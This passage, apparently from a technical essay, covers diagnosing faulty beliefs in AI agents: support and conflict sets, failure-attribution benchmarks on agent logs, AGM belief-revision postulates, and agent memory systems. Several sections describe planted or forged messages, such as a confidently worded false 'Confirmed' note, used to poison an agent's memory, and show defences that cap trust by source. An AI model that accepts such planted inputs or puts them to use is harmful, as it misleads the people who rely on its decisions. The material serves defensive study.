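Here, a "wrong" source is one that is unreliable on this occasion, though its report may still be true by luck. De Kleer and Williams likewise allow that a faulty component may happen to give the correct output. If a wrong source instead always reported the opposite of the truth, the figure would change little, becoming 0.78 if the prior probability that the supplier was certified is 50%.

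### When one source has copied another

Now suppose that the inspectors never saw a certificate and simply copied the registry entry into their report. B is then wrong whenever A is, so the two errors are really one:

- F is wrong: 0.02
- F is right, and A is wrong, along with its copy: 0.98 × 0.05 = 0.049

The total is 0.069, and the probability that F is at fault falls to

0.02 / 0.069 ≈ 0.29

The registry is now the most likely source of the error, although the wording of all three reports hasn't changed. If the auditor thinks there is an even chance that the inspectors copied the entry, the probability that F is at fault is 0.43. F is no longer the more likely source once the chance of copying exceeds about a third.

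De Kleer and Williams assumed that components fail independently, and noted that dependent faults would require "voluminous data". An agent's record can supply some of that data. If it shows that B is a copy of A, B should have the justification ({A}, ∅, B) instead of being an assumption. This leaves {A} as the only support set for "eligible" and {A, F} as the only conflict set. The program then gets 0.29 without a special rule for copies.

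An agent should record which reports it read and where each one got its information. Agents can easily duplicate evidence themselves. If one agent saves a registry result as a note and a second agent cites that note in a summary, the memory store contains two statements that look like separate evidence, though both come from the same result. Outside documents are harder to trace, because an inspection report may not disclose its sources and the auditor may have to ask for them.

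Two sources can also share an error even if neither copied the other. Suppose the agent used the same supplier number to find both documents. "This is the right number" is then a further assumption, D, which is easy to overlook, and "eligible" has the support sets {A, D} and {B, D}. If D has a 1% chance of being wrong, that error is twice as likely as A and B both being wrong, and the probability that F is at fault drops from 0.80 to 0.58.

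### Choosing the next check

The auditor can usually investigate further, and de Kleer and Williams provide a way to choose what to check. They measure the remaining uncertainty by the entropy H of the explanations' probabilities, using the same formula that Graham and colleagues applied to the spread of a model's answers. Entropy is highest when all explanations are equally likely and zero when one is certain. For a check x with possible results v₁, v₂ and so on, the expected entropy afterwards is

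Hₑ(x) = Σₖ P(x = vₖ) H(x = vₖ)

where H(x = vₖ) is the entropy that would remain after that result. The best check has the lowest Hₑ. Looking ahead through every possible sequence of checks would take too much computation, so their program considers only the next one. Siddiqi and Huang, who study the same problem, note that even the number of explanations can grow exponentially with the number of components.

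In the circuit, the program measures the output of one multiplier, because that measurement is the only one that separates the two single-component explanations. For the supplier, assume that the three sources are independent and that a check always reveals whether its source is wrong. The reduction in entropy, in bits (one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss), is:

| Source checked | Chance of finding it wrong | Reduction in uncertainty about all three sources | Reduction in uncertainty about F alone |
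|---|---|---|---|
| A: registry lookup | 24% | 0.79 | 0.56 |
| B: inspection report | 28% | 0.85 | 0.47 |
| F: official's message | 80% | 0.72 | 0.72 |

The inspection report is the best thing to check for an auditor who wants to know the state of every source, because the result is the hardest to predict. But an auditor who only needs to decide whether to trust the official should check the official's message. De Kleer and Williams assumed that all checks take the same effort. If a call to the official takes five minutes and a new inspection takes a week, the auditor should clearly call first in either case.

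The check must also use new evidence. Repeating the registry lookup would catch a mistyped supplier number, but it would return the same answer if the registry entry is wrong.

### Finding the faulty step in an agent's log

Agent developers face a similar problem, which they call failure attribution. They try to find the decisive error in the log of a failed run. This is the earliest mistake whose correction would have made the run succeed. The standard test is Who&When, a 2025 benchmark of 184 failed runs by teams of agents, in which human annotators marked the responsible agent and the faulty step. An algorithm assembled the teams in 126 of the runs, and those logs have at most ten steps. The other 58 come from hand-built systems and average 29 steps.

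Showing a model the whole log works poorly. In *DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), three recent models picked the exact step at fault in 15% to 18% of the runs. To improve on this, *AgenTracer* trains a small model on failures created by replaying runs with corrections and by inserting faults. *FALAT* (Rafi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) has a model describe how the task ought to go before it reads the individual steps. The model then labels the links between suspicious steps, for example as building on an earlier error or correcting it, and assesses whether fixing a given step would have made the run succeed.

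Deng and colleagues' method, DeFA, has a model draw a graph showing which earlier results each step used. The model marks steps that may have broken the task's requirements, traces how each possible error spread, and then chooses the decisive one. In one run, an agent retrieved a table of film rankings and a second agent compared it with another ranking. The final answer was that five films appeared in both, but the correct answer was six. The retrieved table was right, but the second agent had left out *Demon Slayer*. DeFA followed the links back from the answer and placed the error at the comparison rather than the retrieval.

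The table gives the share of runs in which each method found the exact step. The last column shows weighted averages, except for DeFA's figure, which Deng and colleagues report directly.

| Method and model | Short logs | Long logs | All logs |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgenTracer, own 8-billion-parameter model | 37.3% | 20.7% | 32% |
| FALAT, MiniMax 2.5 | 46.0% | 25.9% | 40% |
| FALAT, DeepSeek V3.2 | 38.0% | 29.1% | 35% |
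| DeFA, GLM-5.2 | not reported | not reported | 52.7% |
| Direct question, GPT-5.6 Terra | 52.4% | 35.7% | 47% |
| Direct question, Claude Opus 5 | 50.8% | 35.7% | 46% |

The last two rows come from *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026). Their percentages correspond to whole numbers of runs out of 63 and 28, so the study probably used about half the benchmark. With so few runs, a gap of five or six points from DeFA could be chance. A strong model with a plain question may therefore do about as well as a weaker model with an elaborate method. DeFA's evaluation did not include GPT-5.6 or Claude, so it is unknown how much DeFA would improve their results.

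Zheng and colleagues also found that small models' activations contain more information about the error than their answers do. When asked about each step in turn, Qwen2.5-7B identified the right step in 13% of the short logs, while a probe on its activations identified it in 48%. The probe was trained on labelled runs from the same benchmark, so it may partly have learned where errors tend to occur.

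*Who&When Pro*, a 2026 successor, contains 12,326 failed runs. Its designers replay a successful run exactly up to some point and then insert a failure, so they know where each error began. On 300 of its text logs, DeFA with GLM-5.2 found the exact step 80.3% of the time, the highest figure in Deng and colleagues' comparison. Without DeFA, GLM-5.2 scored 69.7% by reading the whole log. A single deliberate failure in an otherwise sound run is probably easier to find than the errors agents make on their own.

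These methods are not accurate enough to decide an audit on their own, and their accuracy declines on longer logs. On the Who&When runs with 33 to 130 steps, DeFA found the exact step of the error only 17.2% of the time, and an agent that works for a week will produce a far longer log. The methods are more useful for narrowing a search. DeFA came within three steps of the error in 71.7% of all Who&When runs, so a person who reads three steps on either side of its answer will usually find the mistake.

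### Where recorded dependencies help

There is good evidence that links between steps help a model find an error. Deng and colleagues tested their method on Who&When using GLM-5.2. Accuracy fell from 52.7% to 42.4% when they removed the graph of which steps used which, and to 36.4% when they also removed the graph of how errors spread. Another version kept the same shortlist of steps and the same evidence but hid the links between them when the model made its final choice, and its accuracy was 40.2%. The links therefore help a model choose between suspected steps as well as find them. In Rafi and colleagues' tests, removing the labels on the links lowered the score by 4.7 points on short logs and 3.4 on long ones.

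Hou, Pitre and colleagues (2026) use more general dependencies in *EDGE*. Their error dependency graph connects categories of error, such as formatting errors and failures to handle context, based on how often one precedes the other across many logs and makes it more likely. They test some of the links by repairing the earlier error and checking whether the later one disappears. A model then looks for errors once, and uses the graph to look again for others that are likely to follow.

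This made most models better at identifying which kinds of error a log contained. On one set of logs, GPT-oss-120B's score on a measure that combines missed errors and false alarms rose from 25.8 to 37.2, but Gemini 2.5 Flash's fell from 37.1 to 30.3. Locating the errors remained hard, and even the best model got both the category and the location right only about 15% of the time. Such a graph can help identify what to look for in a log, but it doesn't record which notes in a particular agent's memory depended on which others.

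In all three methods that use dependencies, a model or a statistical procedure works out the links afterwards. Deng and colleagues warn that missing or mistaken links can distort the result, especially in long runs. An agent that recorded its justifications as it worked might avoid some of these errors, but the three studies did not test this. None of them computed conflict sets or used sources' error rates, so the case for applying classical diagnosis to agents rests on its logic and its record with circuits.

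The two approaches also look for different faults. Failure attribution looks for an agent's mistake, while classical diagnosis takes the recorded inferences as given and looks for a false assumption. An agent that correctly reads a false registry entry has made no mistake. De Kleer and Williams count inference steps among the components that may be faulty, which suggests a way to combine the two approaches. Let R be the assumption that the agent read the inspection report correctly. "Eligible" then has the support sets {A} and {B, R}, and the conflict with F has a third explanation, {A, R}, in which the registry is wrong and the agent misread a correct report.

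### Noticing the contradiction

All of these methods begin after someone has found a problem. The logs in Who&When come from runs already known to have failed, and a truth maintenance system has to be told that two beliefs conflict. According to Temple University's notes, the simplest kind of system treats a sentence and its negation as unrelated until a justification connects them. Classical programs could supply that justification by rule, because two different values for the same voltage always conflict. When an agent's beliefs are written in ordinary language, a model has to judge whether they conflict.

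One difficulty is the number of comparisons. A store of 1,000 notes contains 499,500 pairs, and comparing pairs isn't always enough. In an example from the Temple notes, Abbott, Babbitt and Cabot are the only suspects in a murder, and each has an alibi. Together, "One of the three did it" and the three statements of innocence are contradictory, but any three of the four statements are consistent. The same store contains about 41 billion groups of four, so a model can examine only those that seem related. Models also miss conflicts among the notes they do examine, especially conflicts that require working out a consequence, as in the STALE tests.

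De Kleer and Williams point out that incomplete inference leaves too many possible explanations but never rules out the true one, so missing a conflict is safe in that respect. The probabilities can still be badly wrong. If the model detects F's conflict with A but not its conflict with B, the calculated probability that F is at fault is 0.29 instead of 0.80.

False conflicts are more dangerous because they can eliminate the true explanation. Suppose the model wrongly flags a contradiction between the official's message and the delivery email C, which has a 10% chance of error. The explanations become {F} and {A, B, C}, and the probability that F is at fault rises to 0.98. If only A and B are wrong, the program has ruled out the correct explanation.

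Statements that appear to conflict may also both be true. The supplier's certificate could have been valid when the registry and the inspectors recorded it, then expired before the official wrote. De Kleer and Williams could ignore this because they assumed that a measured value stays the same. For an agent, it is safer to record "these reports describe the same certificate at the same time" as a separate assumption, K. The conflict sets then become {A, F, K} and {B, F, K}. If K starts with a 5% chance of being false, the same arithmetic gives a probability of 0.68 that K is false, against 0.27 for F, so the auditor should compare the dates before investigating any of the sources.

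## Deciding what the agent should give up

Diagnosis can rank the suspect beliefs, but someone still has to decide which ones the agent will stop using. Suppose the purchasing manager in the supplier example sees the draft order and replies that this supplier is the wrong choice, without saying why. Deleting "choose this supplier" won't help, because the agent would derive it again from "eligible" and "on time". The agent has to give up something earlier in the derivation. Truth maintenance systems leave that decision to the reasoner or the user, while belief revision theory sets conditions on it.

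### The postulates for revision

In the AGM notation introduced earlier, K is the agent's closed set of beliefs, K + p expands it by p, and K * p revises it by p. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists six basic postulates for revision and two supplementary ones, which are the last two rows here:

| Postulate | In symbols | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Closure | K * p = Cn(K * p) | The new set contains everything that follows from it |
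| Success | p ∈ K * p | The agent believes the new information |
| Inclusion | K * p ⊆ K + p | The agent adds only the new information and what follows from it and the old beliefs |
| Vacuity | If ¬p ∉ K, then K * p = K + p | If the new information conflicts with nothing, the agent gives up nothing |
| Consistency | K * p is consistent if p is | No contradiction remains unless the new information is itself contradictory |
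| Extensionality | If p and q are logically equivalent, then K * p = K * q | Wording makes no difference |
| Superexpansion | K * (p ∧ q) ⊆ (K * p) + q | Learning p and q together adds nothing beyond revising by p and then adding q |
| Subexpansion | If ¬q ∉ K * p, then (K * p) + q ⊆ K * (p ∧ q) | If q fits with the result of learning p, learning both together loses nothing either |

Camargo (2026), in *Study on Quantitative Dynamic Epistemic Logic for Belief Revision*, points out that the postulates describe how a rational agent revises its beliefs, so people who break them are not counterexamples to the theory. A language model that breaks one has likewise made a mistake by the theory's standard.

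The Levi identity, K * p = (K ÷ ¬p) + p, breaks revision into a contraction by ¬p followed by the addition of p. Adding p is mechanical, so the agent only has to choose what to give up in the contraction. The AGM construction, called partial meet contraction, starts from the largest subsets of K that do not imply ¬p. A selection function picks the best of these subsets, and the agent keeps the beliefs that all the selected ones share. A representation theorem establishes that a revision operation satisfies the six basic postulates if and only if it comes from a contraction of this kind.

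An agent could satisfy all eight postulates and still give up beliefs unrelated to what it has just learned. The Encyclopedia describes an operation that adds p to K if the two are consistent, and otherwise replaces K with p and its consequences. An agent using this operation would respond to the official's message about the certificate by also forgetting the delivery date and the budget. Later theorists therefore added a relevance condition, which splits the beliefs into parts that share no vocabulary and lets new information change only the parts that share vocabulary with it.

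### Ranking beliefs by reluctance to give them up

Gärdenfors's entrenchment ranking gives the selection a basis. Here p < q means that the agent would give up p before q. A belief can't be more entrenched than its own consequences, because anyone who gives up a consequence must give up the belief as well. It follows from his conditions that a conjunction is exactly as entrenched as its weaker part. When the agent contracts by p, it keeps a belief q if

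p < (p ∨ q)

Let e stand for "eligible" and t for "on time", and suppose t is less entrenched than e (t < e) because a promise is easier to doubt than a certificate. After the manager's reply, the agent has to stop believing e ∧ t, which is as entrenched as t. To decide whether to keep e, it compares e ∧ t with (e ∧ t) ∨ e, which is equivalent to e. Since e is more entrenched than e ∧ t, the agent keeps e. To decide whether to keep t, it compares e ∧ t with t. They are equally entrenched, so the agent gives up t. If e and t were equally entrenched, it would give up both.

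Camargo describes a simple way to store such a ranking. Each possible situation gets a whole number for how implausible it is, and the higher the number up to which a claim stays true, the more firmly the agent believes it. The supplier agent might give 0 to "certified and punctual", 1 to "certified but late" and 2 to "uncertified but punctual". If it then learns that "certified and punctual" is wrong, it moves to "certified but late" and stops believing that the supplier is punctual.

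The contraction operations that can be defined by an entrenchment ranking are exactly those that satisfy all eight contraction postulates, six basic and two supplementary. An agent that satisfies all eight therefore behaves as if it consulted a single consistent ranking. That ranking need not be sensible, since an agent that trusted anonymous emails more than the registry could still satisfy every postulate. Gärdenfors suggested ranking beliefs by their explanatory power, so that laws of nature outrank single facts, but this is little help in ranking two certificates and an email. Almeida and Casals acknowledge that the theory offers limited guidance on how to get a ranking from users, data or experts.

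### Separating assumptions from consequences

A closed set K is a poor record for an audit because it gives all beliefs the same status. It contains the registry result and "eligible", but nothing marks one as the reason for the other. It also contains countless sentences that nobody would write down, such as "the supplier is certified or the moon is made of cheese".

The Encyclopedia shows why this matters with an example. Abe and Bob both believe that the Liberal Party will support a steel subsidy (p) and that Ms Smith, a Liberal member of parliament, will vote for it (q). Abe holds p and q separately. Bob holds p and "Smith will vote for it if and only if the party supports it", and derives q. Their closed sets are identical, but when both learn that the party will oppose the subsidy, Abe still expects Smith to vote for it and Bob now expects her not to. An auditor who had only the closed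 set could not have predicted this difference.

In classical logic, a contradiction implies every sentence, so the only inconsistent set closed under logical consequence is the set of all sentences. If an agent's record were closed in this way, a single unresolved conflict about a certificate would leave the record with no information.

Sven Ove Hansson's work on *belief bases* avoids both problems. A base is a set of sentences that the agent holds independently. The agent derives its other beliefs from the base and gives them up when they lose their support. A base can contain a contradiction in one place and stay informative elsewhere. To restore consistency, the agent contracts the base by the contradiction, an operation called consolidation.

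### Kernel contraction and the link to support sets

Let N be the agent's base. A *kernel* for p is a subset of N that implies p and has no smaller subset that also implies it. To stop believing p, the agent has to break every kernel. An *incision function* σ picks at least one member from each, and the agent gives up whatever σ picks:

N ÷ p = N \ σ(kernels of p)

If we treat the recorded justifications in the supplier example as fixed rules and A, B and C as the base, the kernels for "choose this supplier" are {A, C} and {B, C}. The agent can therefore give up the choice by dropping either C or both A and B. It could also drop all three, which makes sense if it has no idea which are wrong.

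Kernel contraction allows σ to pick A from {A, C} and C from {B, C}, which leaves only B. Dropping C alone would have been enough, so the agent loses A unnecessarily. Partial meet contraction rules out this result. On a base, it satisfies a postulate called Relevance, which requires that if the agent gives up q, then some set containing everything it kept, and nothing it didn't have before, does not imply p but would imply it if q were added.

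These kernels are the support sets that de Kleer's system computes, the minimal sets of assumptions sufficient to derive a belief. The kernels of a contradiction are the conflict sets, and Reiter's diagnoses are the minimal sets of assumptions whose removal breaks every conflict. This correspondence is the strongest technical link between the two traditions. A truth maintenance system can compute the options, and belief revision theory can then constrain the choice among them.

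The match holds only if the record is complete and the base is consistent. If nobody recorded that B supports "eligible", the only kernel on record is {A, C}, and giving up A looks sufficient although the inspection report still supports the choice. If the base is inconsistent, {A, F}, the clash between the registry and the official, counts in classical logic as a kernel for every belief in the store. De Kleer's program deletes such sets. The base can be inconsistent when the auditor is looking for the kernels of the contradiction itself.

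The error rates from the diagnosis can supply the ranking. Suppose C has a 10% chance of being wrong, A 5% and B 10%, and the errors are independent. The probability that C is right but both certificates are wrong is then 0.9 × 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.0045. If the manager's objection means that either this has happened or C is wrong, the probability that C is wrong is 0.10 / (0.10 + 0.0045), or about 96%.

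But the manager may have objected to the price. In that case, the faulty belief is the rule that an eligible and punctual supplier is the right choice. The agent can consider giving up this rule only if it is in the base. If it is, every kernel contains it, so the agent has a third option of dropping the rule alone. An agent's record should list such rules as assumptions, at least when the company can change them.

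### Whether a belief should come back

The basic contraction postulates include one called Recovery:

K ⊆ (K ÷ p) + p

Under the recovery postulate, an agent that gives up p and later accepts it again regains every belief it lost by giving up p. The Encyclopedia calls this the most debated postulate of belief change. In its best-known counterexample, you read in a book that Cleopatra had a son and a daughter, then learn that the book is a novel and stop believing that she had a child at all. A reliable source then confirms that she had a child. Recovery would restore your belief in both the son and the daughter, although your only evidence for either was the novel.

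Agents would run into this regularly. Suppose the agent drops "eligible" because both certificates turn out to concern another company, and the supplier then sends its own valid certificate. The agent should believe "eligible" again, but not that the registry lists this supplier. Doyle's procedure handles this correctly because it restores a belief only when a recorded justification for it is valid again.

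Recovery is meant to stop an agent from giving up more than it needs to, and nobody has found a satisfactory replacement for closed sets. A weaker-looking condition, that the agent may give up only beliefs that help to imply p, turns out to entail Recovery. Severe withdrawal, the most plausible alternative, avoids Recovery but links unrelated beliefs. If you believe that your car is outside and that Shakespeare wrote *The Tempest*, giving up at least one of these beliefs would make you give up the other. Belief bases don't have this problem, because Relevance prevents needless losses and Recovery does not hold.

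In *Graph-Native Cognitive Memory for AI Agents*, Park (2026) takes this route for Kumiho, a commercial memory system. Kumiho never overwrites a belief. It stores a new version, links it to the old one and moves a pointer to the new version, so the agent doesn't retrieve the old version by default but it remains available for inspection. Park proves that this satisfies the basic revision postulates from Success to Extensionality, along with Relevance, and rejects Recovery. Whether it satisfies Superexpansion and Subexpansion remains open, so there is no proof yet that Kumiho's revisions follow a single ranking.

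### Whether the agent must accept what it is told

Success, the most controversial revision postulate, requires the agent to believe any new input. If the supplier agent satisfies Success and someone emails it a forged notice that a competitor has lost its certificate, the agent will believe the notice and drop any beliefs that conflict with it.

One defence is that Success applies only after the agent has decided to accept the input. *Non-prioritized* revision makes that earlier decision explicit, and theorists have proposed several forms of it:

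- *Semi-revision* adds the input to the base and then restores consistency, which may mean dropping the input.
- *Screened revision* protects a set of core beliefs and refuses any input that conflicts with them.
- *Credibility-limited revision* defines a set of credible sentences. The agent revises by an input in that set and ignores any other.
- *Selective revision* accepts part of the input: K ∘ p = K * f(p), where f(p) is normally something weaker that follows from p.

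*Interval Orders, Biorders and Credibility-limited Belief Revision* (2026) studies versions of these operators based on different kinds of ordering, including some that guarantee Consistency but not Success.

An agent's record can also separate a message from its content. Camargo notes that AGM covers only beliefs about the world as it was before the message, so it cannot represent "I was informed that p", which an audit needs. The agent can always record that the notice arrived, when and from whom, and treat "the competitor has lost its certificate" as a further belief that it may refuse. If it refuses that belief and the notice turns out to be genuine, the evidence is still in the record.

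### Learning that a belief was wrong and learning that the world changed

The supplier agent may stop expecting delivery on 1 March because the email was a forgery or because the port closed yesterday. Logicians call the first kind of change revision and the second *update*. "On time" goes *out* either way, but the rest of the record should differ:

| | The email was forged | The port closed yesterday |
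|---|---|---|
| "The supplier promised 1 March" | Was never true | Is still true |
| "On time", as the agent believed it last week | Had no good support | Had good support |
| Other beliefs taken from the email | Lose that support | Keep it |
| The decision to choose this supplier | Rested on a false belief | Was reasonable when made |

An auditor who confuses the two could blame the agent for a sound decision or leave other claims from a forged email in use. Doyle's justifications can represent the difference. If the agent records "on time" as ({C}, {the port is closed}, on time), a forgery removes C, while a closure brings the outlist member "the port is closed" *in* and leaves C unchanged.

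The logical rules differ too. In the Encyclopedia's example, an agent knows that there is either a book or a magazine on a table, but not both. It should conclude that there is no magazine if someone tells it that there is a book, but not if someone tells it that a book *has just been put there*. Vacuity requires that conclusion in both cases, because the news conflicts with nothing the agent believed, so Vacuity is wrong for updates. Katsuno and Mendelzon solved this by attaching a time to each sentence. The agent then stores "not both, at 9:00" and "book, at 9:05", and can't conclude anything from them about the magazine at 9:05.

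*The logic of KM belief update* (Bonanno, 2026) translates the theories of belief revision and belief update into one modal logic and shows that the logic of revision contains the logic of update. A system can therefore obey every axiom for update and still treat each change in the world as the discovery of an old mistake, so it also needs a way to distinguish news of a change from the correction of a mistake.

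Some memory systems now check how new statements relate to stored ones. StateGraph, the system in *A State Change Is Local, Its Consequences Are Not* (2026), compares each new statement with any stored one about the same thing and classifies the pair. The classes include update, explicit conflict, implicit invalidation, temporary exception and uncertain. A port closure until April would be a temporary exception, which overrides the old belief only for its duration. Kumiho's main example, in which a client who preferred warm colours "now prefers cool tones", is an update, though Park presents it as revision. This does little harm because the old version stays on record.

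### Corrections that follow one another

A long-running agent receives many corrections, and the AGM postulates say almost nothing about how one revision should affect the next. *Belief Revision and Rational Inference* goes further and finds that they say little about how the revised set depends on the original one. Darwiche and Pearl (1997) proposed four more postulates:

| Postulate | Supplier example |
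|---|---|
| If q implies p, then (K * p) * q = K * q | "Delivery is in April", then "delivery is on 3 April": only the second message matters |
| If q implies ¬p, then (K * p) * q = K * q | "Delivery is in April", then "delivery is in May": the agent ends up as if it had never heard April |
| If K * q implies p, then so does (K * p) * q | If news of a port closure would convince the agent that the parts will be late, it still does when someone has already said so |
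| If K * q does not imply ¬p, then neither does (K * p) * q | If news of a port closure leaves lateness possible, it still does when someone has already said the parts will be late |

All four are based on the idea that learning p should only shift the situations where p is true relative to those where p is false, without changing the ranking within either group.

The rule that an agent must forget a message when a later one contradicts it can make the agent discard correct information. Suppose an email says that delivery has moved to April and that the carrier has changed, and a later message says that delivery is not in April. The rule requires the agent to forget the new carrier too, which is right if the email was forged but wrong if it only contained a typing error in the date. *Belief Revision: A Critique* argues that nobody can accept or reject such postulates without first stating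 what the beliefs and inputs represent. Splitting each message into separate statements with a shared source removes most of the difficulty for an agent, because it can then drop one statement for a typing error or all of them for a forgery.

Because the agent revises its beliefs repeatedly, an auditor also needs to know how it ranks them. Two agents with identical notes can respond differently to the next correction if they rank those notes differently.

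### How hard the computation is

Almeida and Casals classify AGM revision as co-NP-complete in the worst case, so no known method is fast on every input. Much of the difficulty comes from checking whether one statement follows from others. With n true-or-false statements there are 2ⁿ combinations of values, and a program may have to rule out nearly all of them to confirm one consequence.

An agent's record can avoid most of this if it contains only plain facts and justifications without outlists, because a program can follow those quickly. Park makes a similar trade-off by limiting Kumiho's formal results to simple statements with a subject, a relation and an object.

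Finding the *smallest* set of assumptions whose removal breaks every kernel is a version of the hitting-set problem, which is NP-hard. A program can easily find a set with no unnecessary removals, though it may not be the smallest. The program starts with no assumptions and adds them back from the most entrenched to the least, leaving out any that would restore the unwanted belief. With the order A, B, C, it restores both certificates and leaves out the email. This takes one check per assumption and doesn't require listing the kernels.

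### Tests of language models against the postulates

The most direct test is *AGM-Bench*, which turns six AGM postulates and those of Darwiche and Pearl into 2,400 synthetic scenarios. Models scored high on Success and Consistency but systematically failed Inclusion and Preservation. This is the pattern described earlier, in which models accept new information but drop unrelated beliefs. The reasoning models, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, did better than ordinary chat models on single revisions, but their performance fell faster over successive revisions.

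A model that scores high on Success reliably accepts corrections, which is useful, but it will probably accept planted ones as well. The result on repeated revision matters most for long-running agents, though it comes from models that are now old.

*DeltaLogic* (Dhanda, 2026) tested a narrower skill. A model answers "true", "false" or "uncertain" to a question about some premises, then answers again after one premise changes. Dhanda calls it inertia when a model is right at first but keeps its answer after the correct answer has changed.

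| Model | Episodes | Right before the change | Right after it | Inertia | Answered "uncertain" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 30 | 30.0% | 40.0% | 40.0% | 100% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 30 | 66.7% | 46.7% | 60.0% | 0% |
| Qwen3-4B | 20 | 65.0% | 45.0% | 60.0% | 0% |
| Phi-4-mini | 20 | 95.0% | 85.0% | 20.0% | 35.0% |

The average combines very different results. Qwen3-1.7B was always right when a new premise supported the conclusion and always wrong when a supporting premise was removed or a new fact defeated the conclusion. Removing support is contraction, which every revision depends on. Qwen3-4B also failed every case of removed support, while Phi-4-mini got two thirds of them right. The tests covered only tiny models and a few dozen episodes, so the results don't predict how a frontier model would do, but an auditor should include removed support in any test.

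Making a program obey the postulates is easier. Kumiho passed all 49 of Park's automated scenarios, which covered seven postulates and included long dependency chains and rapid successive revisions. This confirms that the store follows its specification, but not that the model using it extracts the right beliefs or acts on the revised ones.

### Weighting updates by the reliability of the source

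To refuse some inputs, an agent needs a measure of which sources to trust. Singh (2026), in *When Does Belief-Based Agent Memory Help?*, studied a memory called Nous that stores a probability for each possible value of a fact. If there are two possible values and a source has reliability r, each report multiplies the odds of what it says by

r / (1 − r)

A report with r = 0.9 multiplies the odds by 9, and one with r = 0.5 has no effect.

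On a subset of LoCoMo, a standard benchmark of long conversations, the weighted update made almost no difference. Nous scored 36.8 with it and 36.3 with a rule that kept the latest value. Singh attributes this to people in those conversations seldom contradicting themselves, which leaves little to weigh. Nous also gave every statement the same reliability.

Singh then had a model estimate reliability from wording, with "confirmed" scoring high and "I think" scoring low, and wrote 60 scenarios with conflicting statements. The table gives the percentage of correct answers about the current value:

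| Scenario | Weighted by reliability | Latest statement | Most frequent statement | Model reads every statement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable fact with false reports | 100 | 42 | 100 | 75 |
| Sources of different reliability | 100 | 25 | 0 | 83 |
| Clear change | 100 | 100 | 83 | 100 |
| Recent change | 100 | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| False statement confident, true one hedged | 0 | 42 | 50 | 17 |

Weighting therefore helps when sources conflict and the agent can tell which to trust. Singh built the first four kinds of scenario so that confident statements were true. The last row shows the results when confident statements are false. Anyone who plants a false statement can write it confidently, and planted messages in the style of "Confirmed: the database is now MongoDB, verified" received an average reliability of 0.96.

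Singh's remedy is to cap trust by where a statement came from:

r = min(trust in the source, confidence of the wording)

Fifty false reports with a source trust of 0.2 failed to overturn a belief that rested on four trusted reports. Keeping the latest value, counting reports and trusting the wording all failed every time against that many false reports. The belief survived when source trust was 0.5 or lower but not when it was above about 0.55, because four reports at 0.9 multiply the odds by 9⁴ = 6,561, while fifty at 0.55 multiply them by about 23,000 in the other direction. The calculation treats all fifty as independent, so an agent that recognised them as copies of one message would be much harder to mislead this way.

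The cap lowers accuracy when an untrusted source is right. When true corrections came from a source with a trust of 0.3, accuracy on the conflict scenarios fell from 100% to 54%. With two possible values, such a report multiplies the odds of the value it gives by 0.43, so the agent counts the report as evidence against that value. For most unreliable sources, it would be more sensible to set trust no lower than 0.5, where their reports have no effect.

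The cap also failed completely when the false statement passed through a trusted tool and was given the tool's rating. Singh found that a statement's trust level has to be based on its origin, but did not build a system that does this, and assigned the levels by hand. A record of justifications already contains the links needed to trace a statement to its origin, as long as the agent names its sources when it summarises them.

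### Graded belief or accept-or-reject

A memory that stores probabilities can postpone a decision that AGM forces at once. Liao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Memory*, give the example of an agent that sees a service time out several times and notes that it has failed. The agent then avoids the service, so it never finds out that the problem was temporary. Their system, BeliefMem, keeps both explanations with a score for each. New evidence of strength Δ raises a score p to

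1 − (1 − p)(1 − Δ)

up to a limit of 0.99. In a simulated household, agents with BeliefMem completed 59.9% of tasks, against 54.0% for the best rival memory. When the researchers planted false conclusions, BeliefMem corrected nearly twice as many as a memory with single conclusions did.

The scores are not calibrated probabilities, and the settings make the system revise its conclusions too readily. A new conclusion starts between 0.7 and 0.9 however weak the evidence, and a conclusion drops to 0.25 as soon as an observation supports a rival. One planted message could therefore rank a false claim above a well-supported one. The rule for combining evidence also treats copies of a report as independent evidence, so two copies of a report with strength 0.7 give a score of 0.91.

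*Fundamental Problems With Model Editing* (2024) treats Bayesian probability as the gold standard for belief revision, since AGM handles only full belief. But an agent eventually has to send the order or not, so it needs a way to turn probabilities into decisions. The obvious rule is to believe any claim whose probability meets some threshold. *On Lockean beliefs that are deductively closed and minimal change* (2025) shows that this rule satisfies Success, Inclusion and Extensionality but can break Closure, Consistency and the requirement to keep old beliefs when nothing conflicts with them.

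Its example has four equally likely situations and an agent that believes any statement at least 75% likely to be true. One statement is true in the first three situations and another in the last three, so the agent believes both. Their conjunction is true in only two situations, so the agent does not believe it. In the same way, the supplier agent could believe "eligible" and "on time" without believing that the supplier is both. If a plan rests on ten independent beliefs, each 95% likely, the chance that all of them are true is only about 60%. The threshold should therefore apply to the whole set of beliefs behind an action. Recorded support sets show which beliefs those are, so an agent can store graded beliefs and make accept-or-reject decisions when it acts.

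### Checkable requirements and a policy stated in advance

The postulates are useful to an auditor because many of them can be tested without knowing which source is right:

| Requirement | Test | Sign of a fault |
|---|---|---|
| Vacuity | Send news that conflicts with nothing | The agent drops an old belief |
| Consistency | Send a credible correction | The agent uses both the old and the new value |
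| Extensionality | Send the same correction in two wordings, to separate copies of the agent | The copies give up different beliefs |
| Superexpansion and Subexpansion | Send two compatible corrections together to one copy and one after the other to another | The copies end up with different beliefs |
| Relevance | List the assumptions the agent gave up | One of them played no part in the conflict |

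Success belongs on the list only for sources that the company has decided to trust. As before, each test needs several runs.

The postulates leave the important choices open, and the company should make them before a conflict arises. It has to decide which sources can change which beliefs, how the sources rank, and what happens in a tie. For the supplier agent, the policy might allow only the registry, the inspectors or the certification body to change what the agent believes about a certification, and require the agent to suspend the order if those sources disagree. An auditor can then check whether the agent followed the policy, which is much easier than judging whether it chose well.

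*Preregistered Belief Revision Contracts* (Alqithami, 2026) turns such a policy into software for groups of agents, which often change their answers under pressure from one another. A contract lists the evidence that permits each kind of update, the order of priority and what to do if no condition is met. A separate program holds the official beliefs, applies the contract and saves a certificate naming the evidence for each change it accepts. Argument alone cannot change which answer ranks first without valid evidence, such as a signed tool result.

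That guarantee doesn't make the answers right. On 200 scientific claims, the system scored 53.0%, compared with 49.0% without the contract and 61.5% for ordinary retrieval from clean sources. Adding the contract improved 20 answers and worsened 12, a difference too small to rule out chance.

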